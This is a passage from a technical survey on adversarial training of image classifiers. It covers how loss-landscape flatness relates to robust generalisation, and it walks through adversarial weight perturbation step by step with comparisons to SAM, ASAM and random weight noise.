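$$g(\alpha)=\rho(w+\alpha d)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_{w+\alpha d}(x_i'),\,y_i\big)$$

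At α = 0 the network is unchanged, and a larger α moves the weights further. If the loss stays low on both sides of α = 0, the landscape is flat in that direction.

The length of d has to be chosen carefully because two networks can make identical predictions with very different weights. Most of these networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so multiplying its input by 10 multiplies its output by 10. Multiplying the weights in one layer by 10 and dividing those in the next by 10 therefore leaves every prediction the same.

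A network with one weight per layer, f(x) = w₂ · ReLU(w₁x), shows the problem. With both weights equal to 1, the output at x = 1 is 1, and adding 0.1 to each weight raises it to 1.21. With w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, the output is still 1, but adding 0.1 to each weight raises it to 2.02. Both pairs of weights give the same function, but the second pair makes it look much sharper.

Filter normalisation, which Li and colleagues had used to plot landscapes in ordinary training, removes this effect. A filter is the group of weights in a convolutional layer that produces one output channel. After drawing d from a Gaussian distribution, the method rescales the part of d belonging to each filter until it is as long as the filter itself:

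$$d_{l,j}\leftarrow\frac{d_{l,j}}{\|d_{l,j}\|}\,\|w_{l,j}\|$$

Here l indexes the layers and j indexes the filters within a layer. A step of α = 0.1 moves every filter by 10% of its own length. In the tiny network, raising each weight by 10% gives 1.21 in both versions (1.1 × 1.1 in the first and 11 × 0.11 in the second).

The adversarial examples must also be regenerated for each perturbed network, because the definition of g contains a maximum over x', and the worst x' for the original network is generally not the worst for a perturbed one. Reusing the original network's examples gives the right loss at α = 0 but too low a loss elsewhere. The error tends to grow with α, so a sharp landscape can look flat. Yu and colleagues in 2018 and Prabhu and colleagues in 2019 both reused examples in this way. According to Wu and colleagues, this is why they failed to find the expected link between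 the landscape and robust generalisation.

Wu and colleagues instead ran PGD from a new random start against each perturbed network. They repeated the plots along ten random directions and got very similarly shaped curves. Two-dimensional plots, which vary the weights along two random directions at once, agreed with the curves at epochs 100, 140 and 200. Each two-dimensional plot took about four days on one graphics card, compared with two hours for a one-dimensional curve.

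### The landscape during training

The main test used the PreAct ResNet-18 whose training and test robustness ended 41 points apart. Wu and colleagues plotted its loss landscape every 20 epochs. Up to the best checkpoint, at epoch 103, the curves were very flat and the robust generalisation gap was small. After that, the curves became sharper as the gap widened. The same pattern appeared when they changed one part of the setup at a time, although the timing differed.

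| Setup | When the gap widened and the landscape sharpened |
|---|---|
| PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, learning rate cut at epochs 100 and 150 | After epoch 103 |
| VGG-19 or WideResNet-34-10 instead | After the first cut |
| CIFAR-100 instead | After the first cut |
| ℓ2 attacks instead | After the first cut |
| Learning rate lowered along a cosine curve | After about epoch 120 |
| Learning rate raised, then lowered in a straight line | After about epoch 175 |
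| SVHN instead | After about epoch 10 |

The differences in timing strengthen this evidence because sharpening tracked the gap rather than a particular epoch. In most of these runs, though, both changes began once the learning rate had become small, so the small learning rate might have caused each of them separately. The loss landscape on SVHN counts against this explanation, since it sharpened long before the first learning-rate cut. The network also fits its training images more closely as every run proceeds, which is another possible common cause.

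### The early-stopping exception

Wu and colleagues then compared the landscapes of several methods on the same network. TRADES, MART, RST and standard adversarial training with early stopping all had flatter landscapes and smaller gaps than standard adversarial training run to the end. Across all the methods, the landscape was flatter when the gap was smaller. The comparison covers only five methods, and the researchers judged flatness by eye.

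Early stopping had the flattest landscape and the smallest gap, but not the highest robust test accuracy. A small gap gives high test accuracy only if training accuracy is high too. At the early-stopped checkpoint, robust accuracy was about 60% on the training images and 53% on the test images, a gap of about seven points. A method with 75% robust accuracy on the training images and an 18-point gap would reach 57% on the test images.

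A flat loss landscape does not by itself guarantee an accurate network. If every weight and bias in a network's final layer is zero, the network gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10% for every image. Filter normalisation also sets the final-layer part of d to zero, so moving along d never changes the output. The landscape is perfectly flat and the gap is zero, but the network does no better than guessing.

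These results support the prediction that, among networks trained on the same data and tested with the same attack, a flatter one should have a smaller gap between its robustness on training images and on test images. Flatness does not predict which network will be the most robust on test images unless the networks have similar robust training accuracies. A smaller gap under PGD also does not guarantee robustness to other attacks. MART had a flatter landscape than standard adversarial training on the PreAct ResNet-18, yet it was less robust under AutoAttack in the later tests by Kanai and colleagues.

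### Putting numbers on flatness

Judging flatness by eye from loss curves can mislead. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, found that training with small batches, or with the Adam optimiser, improved robustness but made the loss landscape look less flat. The landscape of a network trained with AWP looked flat along random directions but very sharp along directions chosen to raise the loss.

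They replaced the plots with two measures. Both use a perturbation ν whose size in each layer is at most a fraction ξ of that layer's weights:

$$\text{average-case}=\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[\rho(w+\nu)\big]-\rho(w),\qquad \text{worst-case}=\max_{\nu}\ \rho(w+\nu)-\rho(w)$$

Lower values mean a flatter landscape. Subtracting ρ(w) stops a network from seeming sharp just because its loss is high. For the average-case measure, Stutz and colleagues set ξ to 0.5, drew ten random perturbations and ran a new attack on the images for each. For the worst-case measure, they adjusted the weights and the images together over 20 gradient steps and kept the worst of ten attempts. They set ξ to only 0.00075 for this measure because the loss rises so fast in the worst directions.

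They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with many methods and settings, usually for 150 epochs, and measured flatness on 1,000 test images. In standard adversarial training, both measures got worse as soon as robust overfitting began. The table shows results for some of the methods at the end of training. Error rates under AutoAttack have been converted to accuracies. Entropy-SGD is an optimiser designed to find flat minima in ordinary training, AutoAugment is a set of strong image alterations, and SiLU is a smooth replacement for ReLU.

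| Method | Robust test accuracy | Gap, in points | Average-case | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 37.2% | 52.1 | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| Label smoothing | 38.8% | 53.2 | 0.65 | 2.72 |
| MART | 39.0% | 40.2 | 0.73 | 3.17 |
| SiLU | 40.0% | 54.4 | 1.71 | 4.20 |
| Entropy-SGD | 41.4% | 12.5 | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| TRADES | 43.3% | 40.9 | 0.57 | 2.25 |
| AWP | 45.7% | 11.2 | 0.35 | 2.68 |
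| AutoAugment | 46.0% | 6.1 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 51.1% | 5.7 | 0.32 | 1.20 |

The four methods with small gaps are also the four flattest on average, which supports the original finding. But label smoothing nearly halved the average-case measure and slightly widened the gap. Entropy-SGD was the flattest, yet its best checkpoint had a robust accuracy of 43.1%, compared with 45.4% for standard adversarial training.

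Across all their networks, Stutz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between average-case flatness and the robust loss on test images. This is a strong correlation, but it is with loss rather than accuracy. During overfitting, the robust test loss rose to around 4, while a classifier that gives ten classes equal probability has a loss of only 2.3. Above that level, lowering the loss mostly means making wrong answers less confident, as label smoothing does by design, and this leaves accuracy nearly unchanged.

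Confidence may also inflate the correlation. A very confident network has a large loss on each mistake, so its loss changes a lot when perturbing the weights creates new mistakes. Flatness and robust test loss were also measured on the same test images. When Stutz and colleagues measured flatness on training images instead, it still predicted the robust test loss, though less closely.

The correlation was only 0.54 for worst-case flatness, which also varied between runs. Retraining the standard network with the same settings changed its worst-case flatness from 6.49 to 5.1. For average-case flatness of the ordinary loss on clean images, the correlation was 0.27, so a network can be flat on clean images and still generalise poorly under attack.

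### A larger and more varied set of networks

The link looks much weaker when researchers vary more of the training setup. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10. They combined three architectures with ordinary training, standard adversarial training, TRADES and MART, and varied the number of attack steps, the batch size, data augmentation, extra data, early stopping and the use of AWP. They ranked the networks by robust generalisation gap under PGD-10 and by each of many measures computed on the training images. Rank correlation ranges from −1, when one ranking reverses the other, to 1, when the two agree completely.

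| Measure | Rank correlation with the gap |
|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes flatness, attacked images | 0.59 |
| PAC-Bayes flatness, clean images | 0.05 |
| Estimated sharpness, attacked images | −0.22 |
| Average flatness | −0.36 |
| Cross-entropy, attacked images | −0.78 |

(PAC-Bayes theory bounds a network's test error using the effect of random noise on its weights. For the first four measures, a positive correlation means that sharper networks had larger gaps.)

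Only one of these flatness measures shows the expected pattern, and it has to be computed on attacked images. The others give weak or reversed correlations. The reliability of all the measures also varied widely between setups, so none can dependably estimate the gap for a single network.

The mix of networks in the set may partly explain the conflict with the earlier results. Networks from ordinary training have almost no robust accuracy on either training or test images, so the gap between the two is close to zero however sharp their adversarial loss is. Including these networks weakens any link between flatness and the gap, for the same reason that early stopping was an exception.

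The average cross-entropy loss on attacked training images, which can be measured without perturbing the weights, predicted the gap better than any flatness measure did. Networks that fit their training attacks closely had large gaps. Flatness could still matter among networks that fit those attacks equally well, but a correlation across all 1,344 networks can't show whether it does.

*On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025) still used the plotting method, with filter normalisation, to study adversarial training spread over several machines, and averaged the curves over many random directions. Methods without a central server tended to give flatter landscapes than centralised training under fairly mild attacks, such as ε = 3/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. The paper leaves open at that point whether flatter networks are always more robust.

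### The parametrisation objection

Dinh and colleagues argued in 2017 that sharpness can depend on how a network is parameterized rather than on the function it computes. Their argument uses the ReLU rescaling described above and applies most directly to the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the steepest direction. If the tiny network has to output 1 at x = 1 and its loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², this eigenvalue is w₁² + w₂² at any perfect solution. It equals 2 when both weights are 1 and about 100 when they are 10 and 0.1. Larger rescalings can make it arbitrarily large without changing any prediction.

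Stutz and colleagues reproduced the problem in a real network. They multiplied the weights of all convolutional layers in their standard ResNet-18 by 2 or by 0.5. The predictions stayed practically the same because the layers that follow standardise their inputs.

| Scale | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 0.5 | 7,936 | 1.36 | 6.50 |
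| × 1 | 1,990 | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| × 2 | 505 | 1.27 | 6.49 |

The eigenvalue changed about sixteenfold between the smallest and largest scales. The two flatness measures barely changed, because they allow larger perturbations when the weights are larger. Stutz and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to random sampling. Filter normalisation also scales perturbations to the size of the weights, so the plots of Wu and colleagues avoid the same problem. The objection therefore applies to the raw Hessian eigenvalue but not to these measures.

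The objection also shows only that sharp solutions can generalise well, not that flat ones can generalise badly. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) points out that rescaling can make a flat solution arbitrarily sharp, but can't make a sharp one arbitrarily flat. In the tiny network, for example, w₁² + w₂² must be at least 2 when w₁w₂ = 1.

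The same paper gives a separate argument that a network can end up somewhere flat without generalising. With the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, the landscape flattens as the network fits its training data extremely closely and the training loss approaches zero. The proof covers ordinary training of small networks with a single input value. In adversarial training, the loss on the training images usually stays well above zero, so this effect is probably weaker.

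Another reply is the measure developed in *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020), which keeps the Hessian but corrects for the size of the weights. In the tiny network, the curvature with respect to w₁ is w₂², and multiplying it by w₁² gives 1 in both versions.

Changes other than rescaling can also leave a network's predictions unchanged. In *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, Opazo (2026) examined a convenient upper bound that researchers use in place of relative flatness. The final layer has one row of weights for each class. Adding the same vector to every row raises all the logits by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities don't change. But the bound includes the total size of these weights, so it grows without limit as the added vector grows. Even a standard convention, setting one class's row to zero, doubles the bound on average compared with an equivalent version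 whose rows average to zero. Opazo fixes this by subtracting the average row from every row before computing the bound.

Filter and layer normalisation have the same gap in principle. A larger common vector makes the final layer's weights larger, which allows larger perturbations and makes the network look sharper. The effect is probably small in the networks above, because the cross-entropy gradient sums to zero across the rows and so never changes their average, while weight decay shrinks the initial average.

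Even a measure without these faults would not guarantee that a particular image is safe from attack. In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026) used relative flatness to derive a distance from an image within which an attack could raise the loss only slightly. They concluded that flatness implies robustness close to an image but not further away. They also found that adversarial examples often lie in large flat regions where the network is confidently wrong.

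Opazo disputes even the guarantee at short distances. At a minimum of the average training loss, the gradients for individual images sum to zero, but each can still be far from zero. A small change to one image then raises its loss in proportion to the size of the change, while the published bound contains only squared and cubed terms. In a counterexample with three training points, the loss rose by more than 210 times what the bound allowed. Opazo also altered the internal features of five CIFAR-10 networks by 0.1% of their length, in the direction that raised the loss fastest. The increase exceeded the bound's squared term for all 2,048 test images in every network.

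## Adversarial weight perturbation, step by step

Flatness of the loss landscape is only a rough guide to robust generalisation, but the link can be tested directly by training for flatness and checking whether the gap between training and test robustness shrinks. TRADES, MART and early stopping flatten the landscape as a side effect. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* uses AWP to make flatness part of the training objective.

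### From a flatness penalty to a min-max problem

Let v be a small change to the weights w. The resulting rise in the adversarial loss, ρ(w + v) − ρ(w), measures how sharp the landscape is in the direction of v. Adding this rise to the loss as a penalty gives

$$\min_w\Big\{\rho(w)+\big[\rho(w+v)-\rho(w)\big]\Big\}=\min_w\ \rho(w+v)$$

The two copies of ρ(w) cancel because the penalty has a coefficient of 1. With any other coefficient c, the objective would be (1 − c)ρ(w) + cρ(w + v), and each update would need training gradients at both w and w + v. AWP keeps the coefficient at 1 and controls the penalty's strength through the size of v.

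The objective still needs a rule for choosing v. AWP takes the permitted change that raises the adversarial loss most:

$$\min_w\ \max_{v\in V}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_{w+v}(x_i'),\,y_i\big)$$

$$V=\{\,v:\ \|v_l\|\le\gamma\,\|w_l\|\ \text{for every layer } l\,\}$$

Here ‖w_l‖ is the Euclidean length of the vector containing all the weights in layer l. With γ = 0.005, the perturbation can move each layer's weights by at most half a percent of that length. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) describes v as a second adversary, which acts on the weights while the first acts on the images.

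PGD can attack each image separately because changing one image affects only the loss on that image. A weight perturbation v affects the loss on every image, so a single v has to be chosen for all of them together. In practice, AWP computes a new v for each batch.

Wu and colleagues say that the two maximisations are not exchangeable, meaning that the maximum over v cannot move inside the average. Suppose two images each have an adversarial loss of 1. One change to the weights raises the first loss to 2 and lowers the second to 0.2, and the opposite change does the reverse. With a shared v the average loss reaches 1.1, while a separate v for each image would make it 2. No single network has both sets of weights, so an average of 2 does not correspond to any point in the landscape.

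The limit on v is relative to the size of each layer's weights, unlike the fixed limit ε on images. Pixel values all lie on the same scale, but the typical size of a weight varies from layer to layer, so a fixed limit could be negligible in one layer and destructive in another. A relative limit also handles the ReLU rescaling that complicates measurements of flatness, because the permitted perturbations scale with the weights. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that researchers have rarely explored which layers benefit from being perturbed.

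### One training update

AWP approximates both maximisations with gradient steps. In its default form, each update has four steps:

1. Attack each image in the batch with PGD-10, using the current network with v = 0.
2. Hold the attacked images fixed and compute the gradient of their average loss with respect to the weights. In every layer, move the weights along this gradient by the full permitted distance.
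3. Compute the gradient again at w + v, using the same attacked images.
4. Return to w and apply the gradient from w + v there.

Let ρ_B be the average loss on the attacked images in the batch, ∇_l its gradient with respect to layer l, and η the learning rate. Steps 2 to 4 are then

$$v_l=\gamma\,\|w_l\|\,\frac{\nabla_l\,\rho_B(w)}{\|\nabla_l\,\rho_B(w)\|}$$

$$w\leftarrow (w+v)-\eta\,\nabla\rho_B(w+v)-v$$

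Subtracting v at the end matters. Without it, every update would leave the weights displaced in a direction chosen to raise the loss.

For example, take a network with one layer and two weights, w = (3, 4), which has length 5. With γ = 0.01, the perturbation can have a length of at most 0.05. If the direction of steepest ascent is the unit vector (0.6, −0.8), then v = (0.03, −0.04) and the perturbed weights are (3.03, 3.96). Suppose the gradient at the perturbed weights is (1, −1) and the learning rate is 0.1. The training step then gives (2.93, 4.06), and subtracting v gives the new weights, (2.9, 4.1).

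If the gradient at the original weights were (0.6, −0.8), standard adversarial training would have moved the weights to (2.94, 4.08). The two results differ only because the gradient changes between w and w + v.

The general algorithm can alternate between attacking the images and perturbing the weights for A rounds, with K₂ ascent steps on the weights in each round. Each step has length γ‖w_l‖/(A·K₂), and a projection shortens v in any layer where it exceeds the limit of γ‖w_l‖. At this step size the projection never changes v, because the steps add up to at most γ‖w_l‖, so extra steps can change the perturbation's direction but cannot make it longer.

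With the default of one round and one step, PGD attacks the network at w, and the training gradient at w + v reuses the resulting images. When Wu and colleagues plotted the loss landscape, they ran a new attack at every point, because old examples underestimate the loss. Reusing the images is less risky in training, where v is tiny, and their tests with more rounds support doing so.

### What AWP penalises to first order

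For a small v, the loss is approximately linear:

$$\rho(w+v)\approx\rho(w)+\sum_l v_l\cdot\nabla_l\,\rho(w)$$

Each product is largest when v_l points along the gradient and has its full permitted length. The worst-case loss is therefore approximately

$$\max_{v\in V}\rho(w+v)\approx\rho(w)+\gamma\sum_l\|w_l\|\,\|\nabla_l\,\rho(w)\|$$

To first order, AWP penalises steep gradients. For a single layer, the penalty is γ‖w‖‖∇ρ‖. Multiplying each layer's gradient norm by the norm of its weights makes the penalty insensitive to rescaling a whole layer. If a layer's weights grow tenfold and the next layer's weights shrink to compensate, the gradient with respect to the first layer shrinks tenfold and the product stays the same.

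In the two-weight example, the gradient at w has length 1, so the penalty is 0.01 × 5 × 1 = 0.05. The true rise in the loss is slightly larger because the slope increases during the step. The dot product of v and the gradient is 0.05 at the start of the step and 0.07 at the end, so if the gradient changes evenly in between, the loss rises by 0.06.

The same approximation shows how the update lowers this penalty. With H for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, the gradient at the perturbed point is

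$$\nabla\rho(w+v)\approx\nabla\rho(w)+Hv$$

The extra term, Hv, is the gradient of the penalty γ‖w‖‖∇ρ‖ when ‖w‖ is treated as a constant. AWP therefore pushes the weights towards regions with smaller gradients without computing H. The penalty's full gradient has a second part, because the limit on v grows with the weights, and AWP leaves it out. In the example, that part is only (0.006, 0.008), compared with (0.4, −0.2) for Hv.

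At an exact minimum of ρ the gradient is zero, so the first-order penalty vanishes and only curvature distinguishes flat minima from sharp ones. But AWP computes v from a single batch, whose gradient is usually not zero even where the average over all batches is zero. The penalty therefore still applies late in training, when robust overfitting begins.

### TRADES-AWP and MART-AWP

AWP can perturb the weights under any adversarial training loss. In TRADES-AWP, PGD first raises the KL divergence between the clean and attacked predictions, as in ordinary TRADES. AWP then computes a weight perturbation v that raises the whole TRADES loss, and the training step lowers the same loss at w + v. Because this loss includes the cross-entropy on clean images, TRADES-AWP also flattens the clean loss, whereas AWP with standard adversarial training computes v from attacked images only.

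MART-AWP uses the ordinary cross-entropy to attack the images, as MART does, and the MART loss in the training step. Between these steps it computes the weight perturbation v. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* specifies the MART loss only for the final update, so it is unclear whether v raises that loss or the ordinary cross-entropy. RST-AWP gives the unlabelled images pseudo-labels and then follows TRADES-AWP.

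### Results across datasets and threat models

Wu and colleagues first compared standard adversarial training with and without AWP on a PreAct ResNet-18. They trained each network for 200 epochs on PGD-10 examples, tested it against PGD-20, and averaged five runs. The ℓ∞ attacks used ε = 8/255 and the ℓ2 attacks used ε = 128/255. Each pair of figures in the table gives accuracy without AWP, then with it.

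| Dataset and attack | Robust, best checkpoint | Robust, last checkpoint | Natural, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 52.79% → 55.39% | 44.44% → 54.73% | 85.57% → 82.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 69.15% → 72.69% | 65.93% → 72.08% | 89.57% → 90.18% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 27.22% → 30.71% | 20.82% → 30.28% | 56.33% → 54.19% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 41.33% → 45.60% | 35.27% → 44.66% | 62.65% → 65.07% |
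| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 53.36% → 59.12% | 44.49% → 55.87% | 92.18% → 93.85% |
| SVHN, ℓ2 | 66.87% → 72.57% | 65.03% → 67.73% | 93.69% → 95.95% |

AWP meets the standard for new methods of beating adversarial training with early stopping. When the best checkpoints are compared, it outperforms standard adversarial training by 2.6 to 5.8 points across all six settings. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks, robust accuracy falls by 0.7 points between the best and last checkpoints with AWP, compared with 8.4 without it. Even the last AWP checkpoint beats the best checkpoint from standard training by 1.9 points.

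AWP does not always reduce robust overfitting, though. On SVHN with ℓ2 attacks, robust accuracy with AWP falls by 4.8 points after the best checkpoint, compared with 1.8 points without it. Final robust accuracy is still higher with AWP because its peak is so much higher.

AWP raises both natural accuracy and robustness in four of the six settings, which suggests that it does more than trade one for the other. Natural accuracy falls only on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with ℓ∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks, AWP adds 2.6 points of robustness and loses 3.6 points of natural accuracy, a result that the trade-off alone could explain.

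Wu and colleagues also compared AWP with four common regularisers on CIFAR-10. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the best checkpoints reached a robust accuracy of 51.6% with an ℓ2 penalty on the weights, 52.0% with an ℓ1 penalty, 52.8% with cutout and 52.9% with mixup. None of these clearly improves on early stopping, as Rice and colleagues had found. Under ℓ2 attacks, mixup raised the best robust accuracy from 69.2% to 70.1%, while AWP reached 72.7%.

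The paper gives two different values of γ for its headline CIFAR-10 result of 55.39%, which makes the result harder to reproduce. The value is γ = 0.01 in the comparison across datasets and γ = 0.005 in the comparison with other regularisers. The natural accuracies, last-checkpoint results and standard deviations also match to two decimal places, so both comparisons almost certainly use the same runs, and one value of γ is probably a mistake.

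### Results under AutoAttack

The main test used Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, with γ = 0.005. Wu and colleagues added AWP to five methods, two of which, RST and pre-training, use extra data. The pre-training method starts from a network already trained on extra data and fine-tunes it for 50 epochs. Each pair again gives accuracy without AWP, then with it.

| Method | Natural | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | AutoAttack gain, in points |
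|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 86.07% → 85.57% | 56.10% → 58.14% | 52.60% → 54.04% | 1.4 |
| TRADES | 84.65% → 85.36% | 56.33% → 59.27% | 53.08% → 56.17% | 3.1 |
| MART | 84.17% → 84.43% | 58.56% → 60.68% | 51.10% → 54.23% | 3.1 |
| Pre-training | 87.89% → 88.33% | 57.37% → 61.40% | 54.92% → 57.39% | 2.5 |
| RST | 89.69% → 88.25% | 62.60% → 63.73% | 59.53% → 60.05% | 0.5 |

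(The first three methods used WideResNet-34-10 and the last two WideResNet-28-10.)

AWP's gains hold up under AutoAttack, unlike MART's original lead over TRADES. The gains for TRADES and MART are slightly larger under AutoAttack than under PGD-20, so they do not come from making PGD less effective. TRADES-AWP beats pre-training without AWP by more than a point, despite using no extra data. In 2020, AWP ranked first on the AutoAttack leaderboard both with and without additional data.

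AWP does not remove MART's weakness. Of the three methods without extra data, MART-AWP is the most robust under PGD-20, but it loses 6.5 points under AutoAttack and ends up almost two points below TRADES-AWP. Its 0.2-point lead over standard adversarial training with AWP is too small to be meaningful, since the standard deviations between runs are as large as 0.4.

RST gains the least from AWP, and its natural accuracy drops by 1.4 points. Its FGSM accuracy also falls, from 69.6% to 67.9%, while no other method becomes less robust to any of the attacks tested. One likely reason for the small gain is that RST's extra images already keep the gap between training and test robustness small, so AWP has less to correct.

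The smaller gain for standard adversarial training may understate the benefit, since Kanai and colleagues later measured a gain of about three points.

### Perturbation size, number of steps and cost

Wu and colleagues varied the settings of AWP one at a time on the PreAct ResNet-18.

| Setting | Values tried | Effect on robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ascent steps on the weights, K₂ | 1, 5, 10 | Almost none |
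| Rounds of alternation, A | 1, 2, 3 | Small gains for much more computation |
| Norm used to measure the size of v | ℓ1, ℓ2 | Almost none |
| Size limit, γ | A wide range | Clear gains from about 0.001 to 0.005 |

The result for K₂ suggests that the loss is close to linear over such short distances, so a single step finds nearly the worst direction. The result for A suggests that adversarial images computed at w remain effective at w + v.

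The size limit, γ, matters most. If it is too small, AWP barely flattens the landscape. As γ increases, the landscape becomes flatter and the robust generalisation gap shrinks, but at γ = 0.02, the flattest setting, both training and test robustness fall. The same happened with early stopping, where a small gap did not help because training robustness was low. Standard adversarial training and TRADES peak at different values of γ, but their useful ranges overlap.

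According to *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022), large perturbations do damage because a network has limited capacity, and withstanding large changes to its weights leaves less of it for resisting changes to its inputs. On this view, robustness to weight changes is useful only up to a point.

With the default settings, AWP adds about 8% to training time. This is consistent with the number of gradient computations, since each update with PGD-10 already needs eleven and AWP adds one to find v, an increase of about 9%. A second round of alternation would nearly double the computation, because the whole PGD attack would run again.

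Wu and colleagues also compared the weights of models trained with and without AWP. The distributions were similar in the early layers, but in the deeper layers AWP gave smaller weights with a more symmetric distribution.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Three related methods also compute training gradients at perturbed weights. They differ from AWP in how they choose the direction and size of the perturbation, and in whether they use attacked images.

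| Method | Direction of the perturbation | Training images | Limit on its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | Gradient of the adversarial loss | Attacked | A fraction γ of each layer's length |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) | Gradient of the ordinary loss | Clean | One fixed radius for the whole network |
| Adaptive SAM (ASAM) | The same gradient, rescaled by the weights | Clean | One radius, measured relative to individual weights or filters |
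| Random weight perturbation | Random | Clean or attacked | Usually scaled to the weights |

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, applied to ordinary training nearly the same idea that AWP applies to adversarial training. With L for the loss on clean images and r for the radius, SAM solves

$$\min_w\ \max_{\|v\|\le r}\ L(w+v),\qquad v\approx r\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\|\nabla L(w)\|}$$

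SAM then computes the gradient at w + v and uses it to update w, as AWP does. For w = (3, 4) and a gradient direction of (0.6, −0.8), the usual SAM radius of 0.05 gives v = (0.03, −0.04), the same as AWP with γ = 0.01. But AWP scales its perturbation with the weights, so at w = (30, 40) it permits a length of 0.5, while SAM still permits only 0.05.

SAM and AWP also divide the perturbation among layers differently. Suppose a network has two layers whose weight vectors each have length 5 and whose gradients have lengths 3 and 4. SAM with a radius of 0.05 moves the first layer by 0.03 and the second by 0.04. AWP with γ = 0.01 moves both by 0.05, whatever the size of their gradients.

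SAM needs two gradient computations per update where ordinary training needs one, so it roughly doubles the computation. AWP adds so little only because adversarial training already takes a lot of computation. To make the comparison fair, Foret and colleagues trained the networks without SAM for twice as many epochs. SAM still lowered the test error of a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 from 2.2% to 1.6%, and that of a ResNet-152 on ImageNet, a much larger dataset of photographs, from 20.3% to 18.4%.

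Two of their side experiments are relevant to AWP's design. Performance got worse when they differentiated through v instead of treating it as a constant. This somewhat supports AWP's simpler update, although they tested it only in ordinary training. They also computed a separate v for each group of m images within a batch and found that smaller groups tended to generalise better. AWP uses one v for the whole batch, and its ablations did not test smaller groups.

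Perturbing the weights can make a network somewhat more robust even when training uses only clean images. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that networks trained with SAM alone resist attacks notably better than those trained with standard optimisers such as Adam. The attacks were ℓ2 with ε = 32/255, a quarter of the size used in the AWP experiments. The result is evidence that flat weights help, but it does not show that SAM can replace training on attacked images.

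### Adaptive SAM and the limits of a layer-wise rule

SAM's fixed radius makes it sensitive to the ReLU rescaling. *ASAM* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the loss |w₁·ReLU(w₂) − 0.04|. SAM with a radius of 0.05 never reaches a solution from (0.3, 0.033), because the perturbation can be larger than the second weight. It does reach one from (0.2, 0.05), where the product of the weights is almost the same.

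ASAM measures the perturbation relative to the weights. In its main version, T is a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values, g is the gradient, and

$$v=r\,\frac{T^2g}{\|Tg\|}$$

For w = (3, 4), g = (0.6, −0.8) and r = 0.01, this gives v ≈ (0.015, −0.035). The first weight moves by about 0.5% of its value and the second by about 0.9%. Larger weights can move further, whereas AWP divides the perturbation within a layer according to the gradient alone.

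A second version of ASAM scales the perturbation filter by filter, as Wu and colleagues do in their landscape plots. Kwon and colleagues show that both versions are unaffected by any rescaling of individual nodes that leaves the loss unchanged, but that scaling by the length of a whole layer, as AWP's limit does, lacks this property.

To see why, suppose a network has two hidden nodes, each with incoming and outgoing weights of 1. Multiplying the first node's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged. But the incoming layer's weights become (10, 1), which increases its length from 1.4 to about 10. With γ = 0.01, AWP can change the second node's incoming weight by at most 1.4% before the rescaling and about 10% after it.

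This flaw is real in theory, but its practical importance for AWP is unclear. In ordinary training, Kwon and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.64 between adaptive sharpness and the generalisation gap, compared with 0.17 for SAM's version of sharpness. They did not measure layer-wise sharpness, which lies between the two. Accuracy also improved much less than the correlation did. A WideResNet-28-10 reached 96.3% on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, 97.0% with SAM and 97.3% with ASAM.

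### Random weight perturbation

The most obvious alternative to AWP is to add random noise to the weights, which needs no extra gradient computation. Wu and colleagues tested this in adversarial training, limiting the size of the noise relative to the weights, as in AWP. The noise clearly raised the adversarial loss of a trained network only at γ = 1, where it has the same norm as the weights. AWP raised the loss much more at γ = 0.005.

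Training with random noise flattened the landscape only at γ = 0.6 or above, and at γ = 1 it was about as flat as with AWP at γ = 0.005. Robust test accuracy barely improved up to γ = 0.3 and began to fall at γ = 0.6. Noise large enough to flatten the landscape also prevented the network from fitting its training attacks.

The geometry of high-dimensional spaces explains much of the difference. In a layer with a million weights, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, and typically only about a thousandth of its length lies along it. That small part is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it, so the first-order effect averages out to zero. For noise u with variance σ² in every weight, what remains is

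$$\mathbb{E}\big[\rho(w+u)\big]\approx\rho(w)+\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

The trace tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Random noise therefore penalises the total curvature, most of which may be in harmless directions, while AWP penalises the steepest slope.

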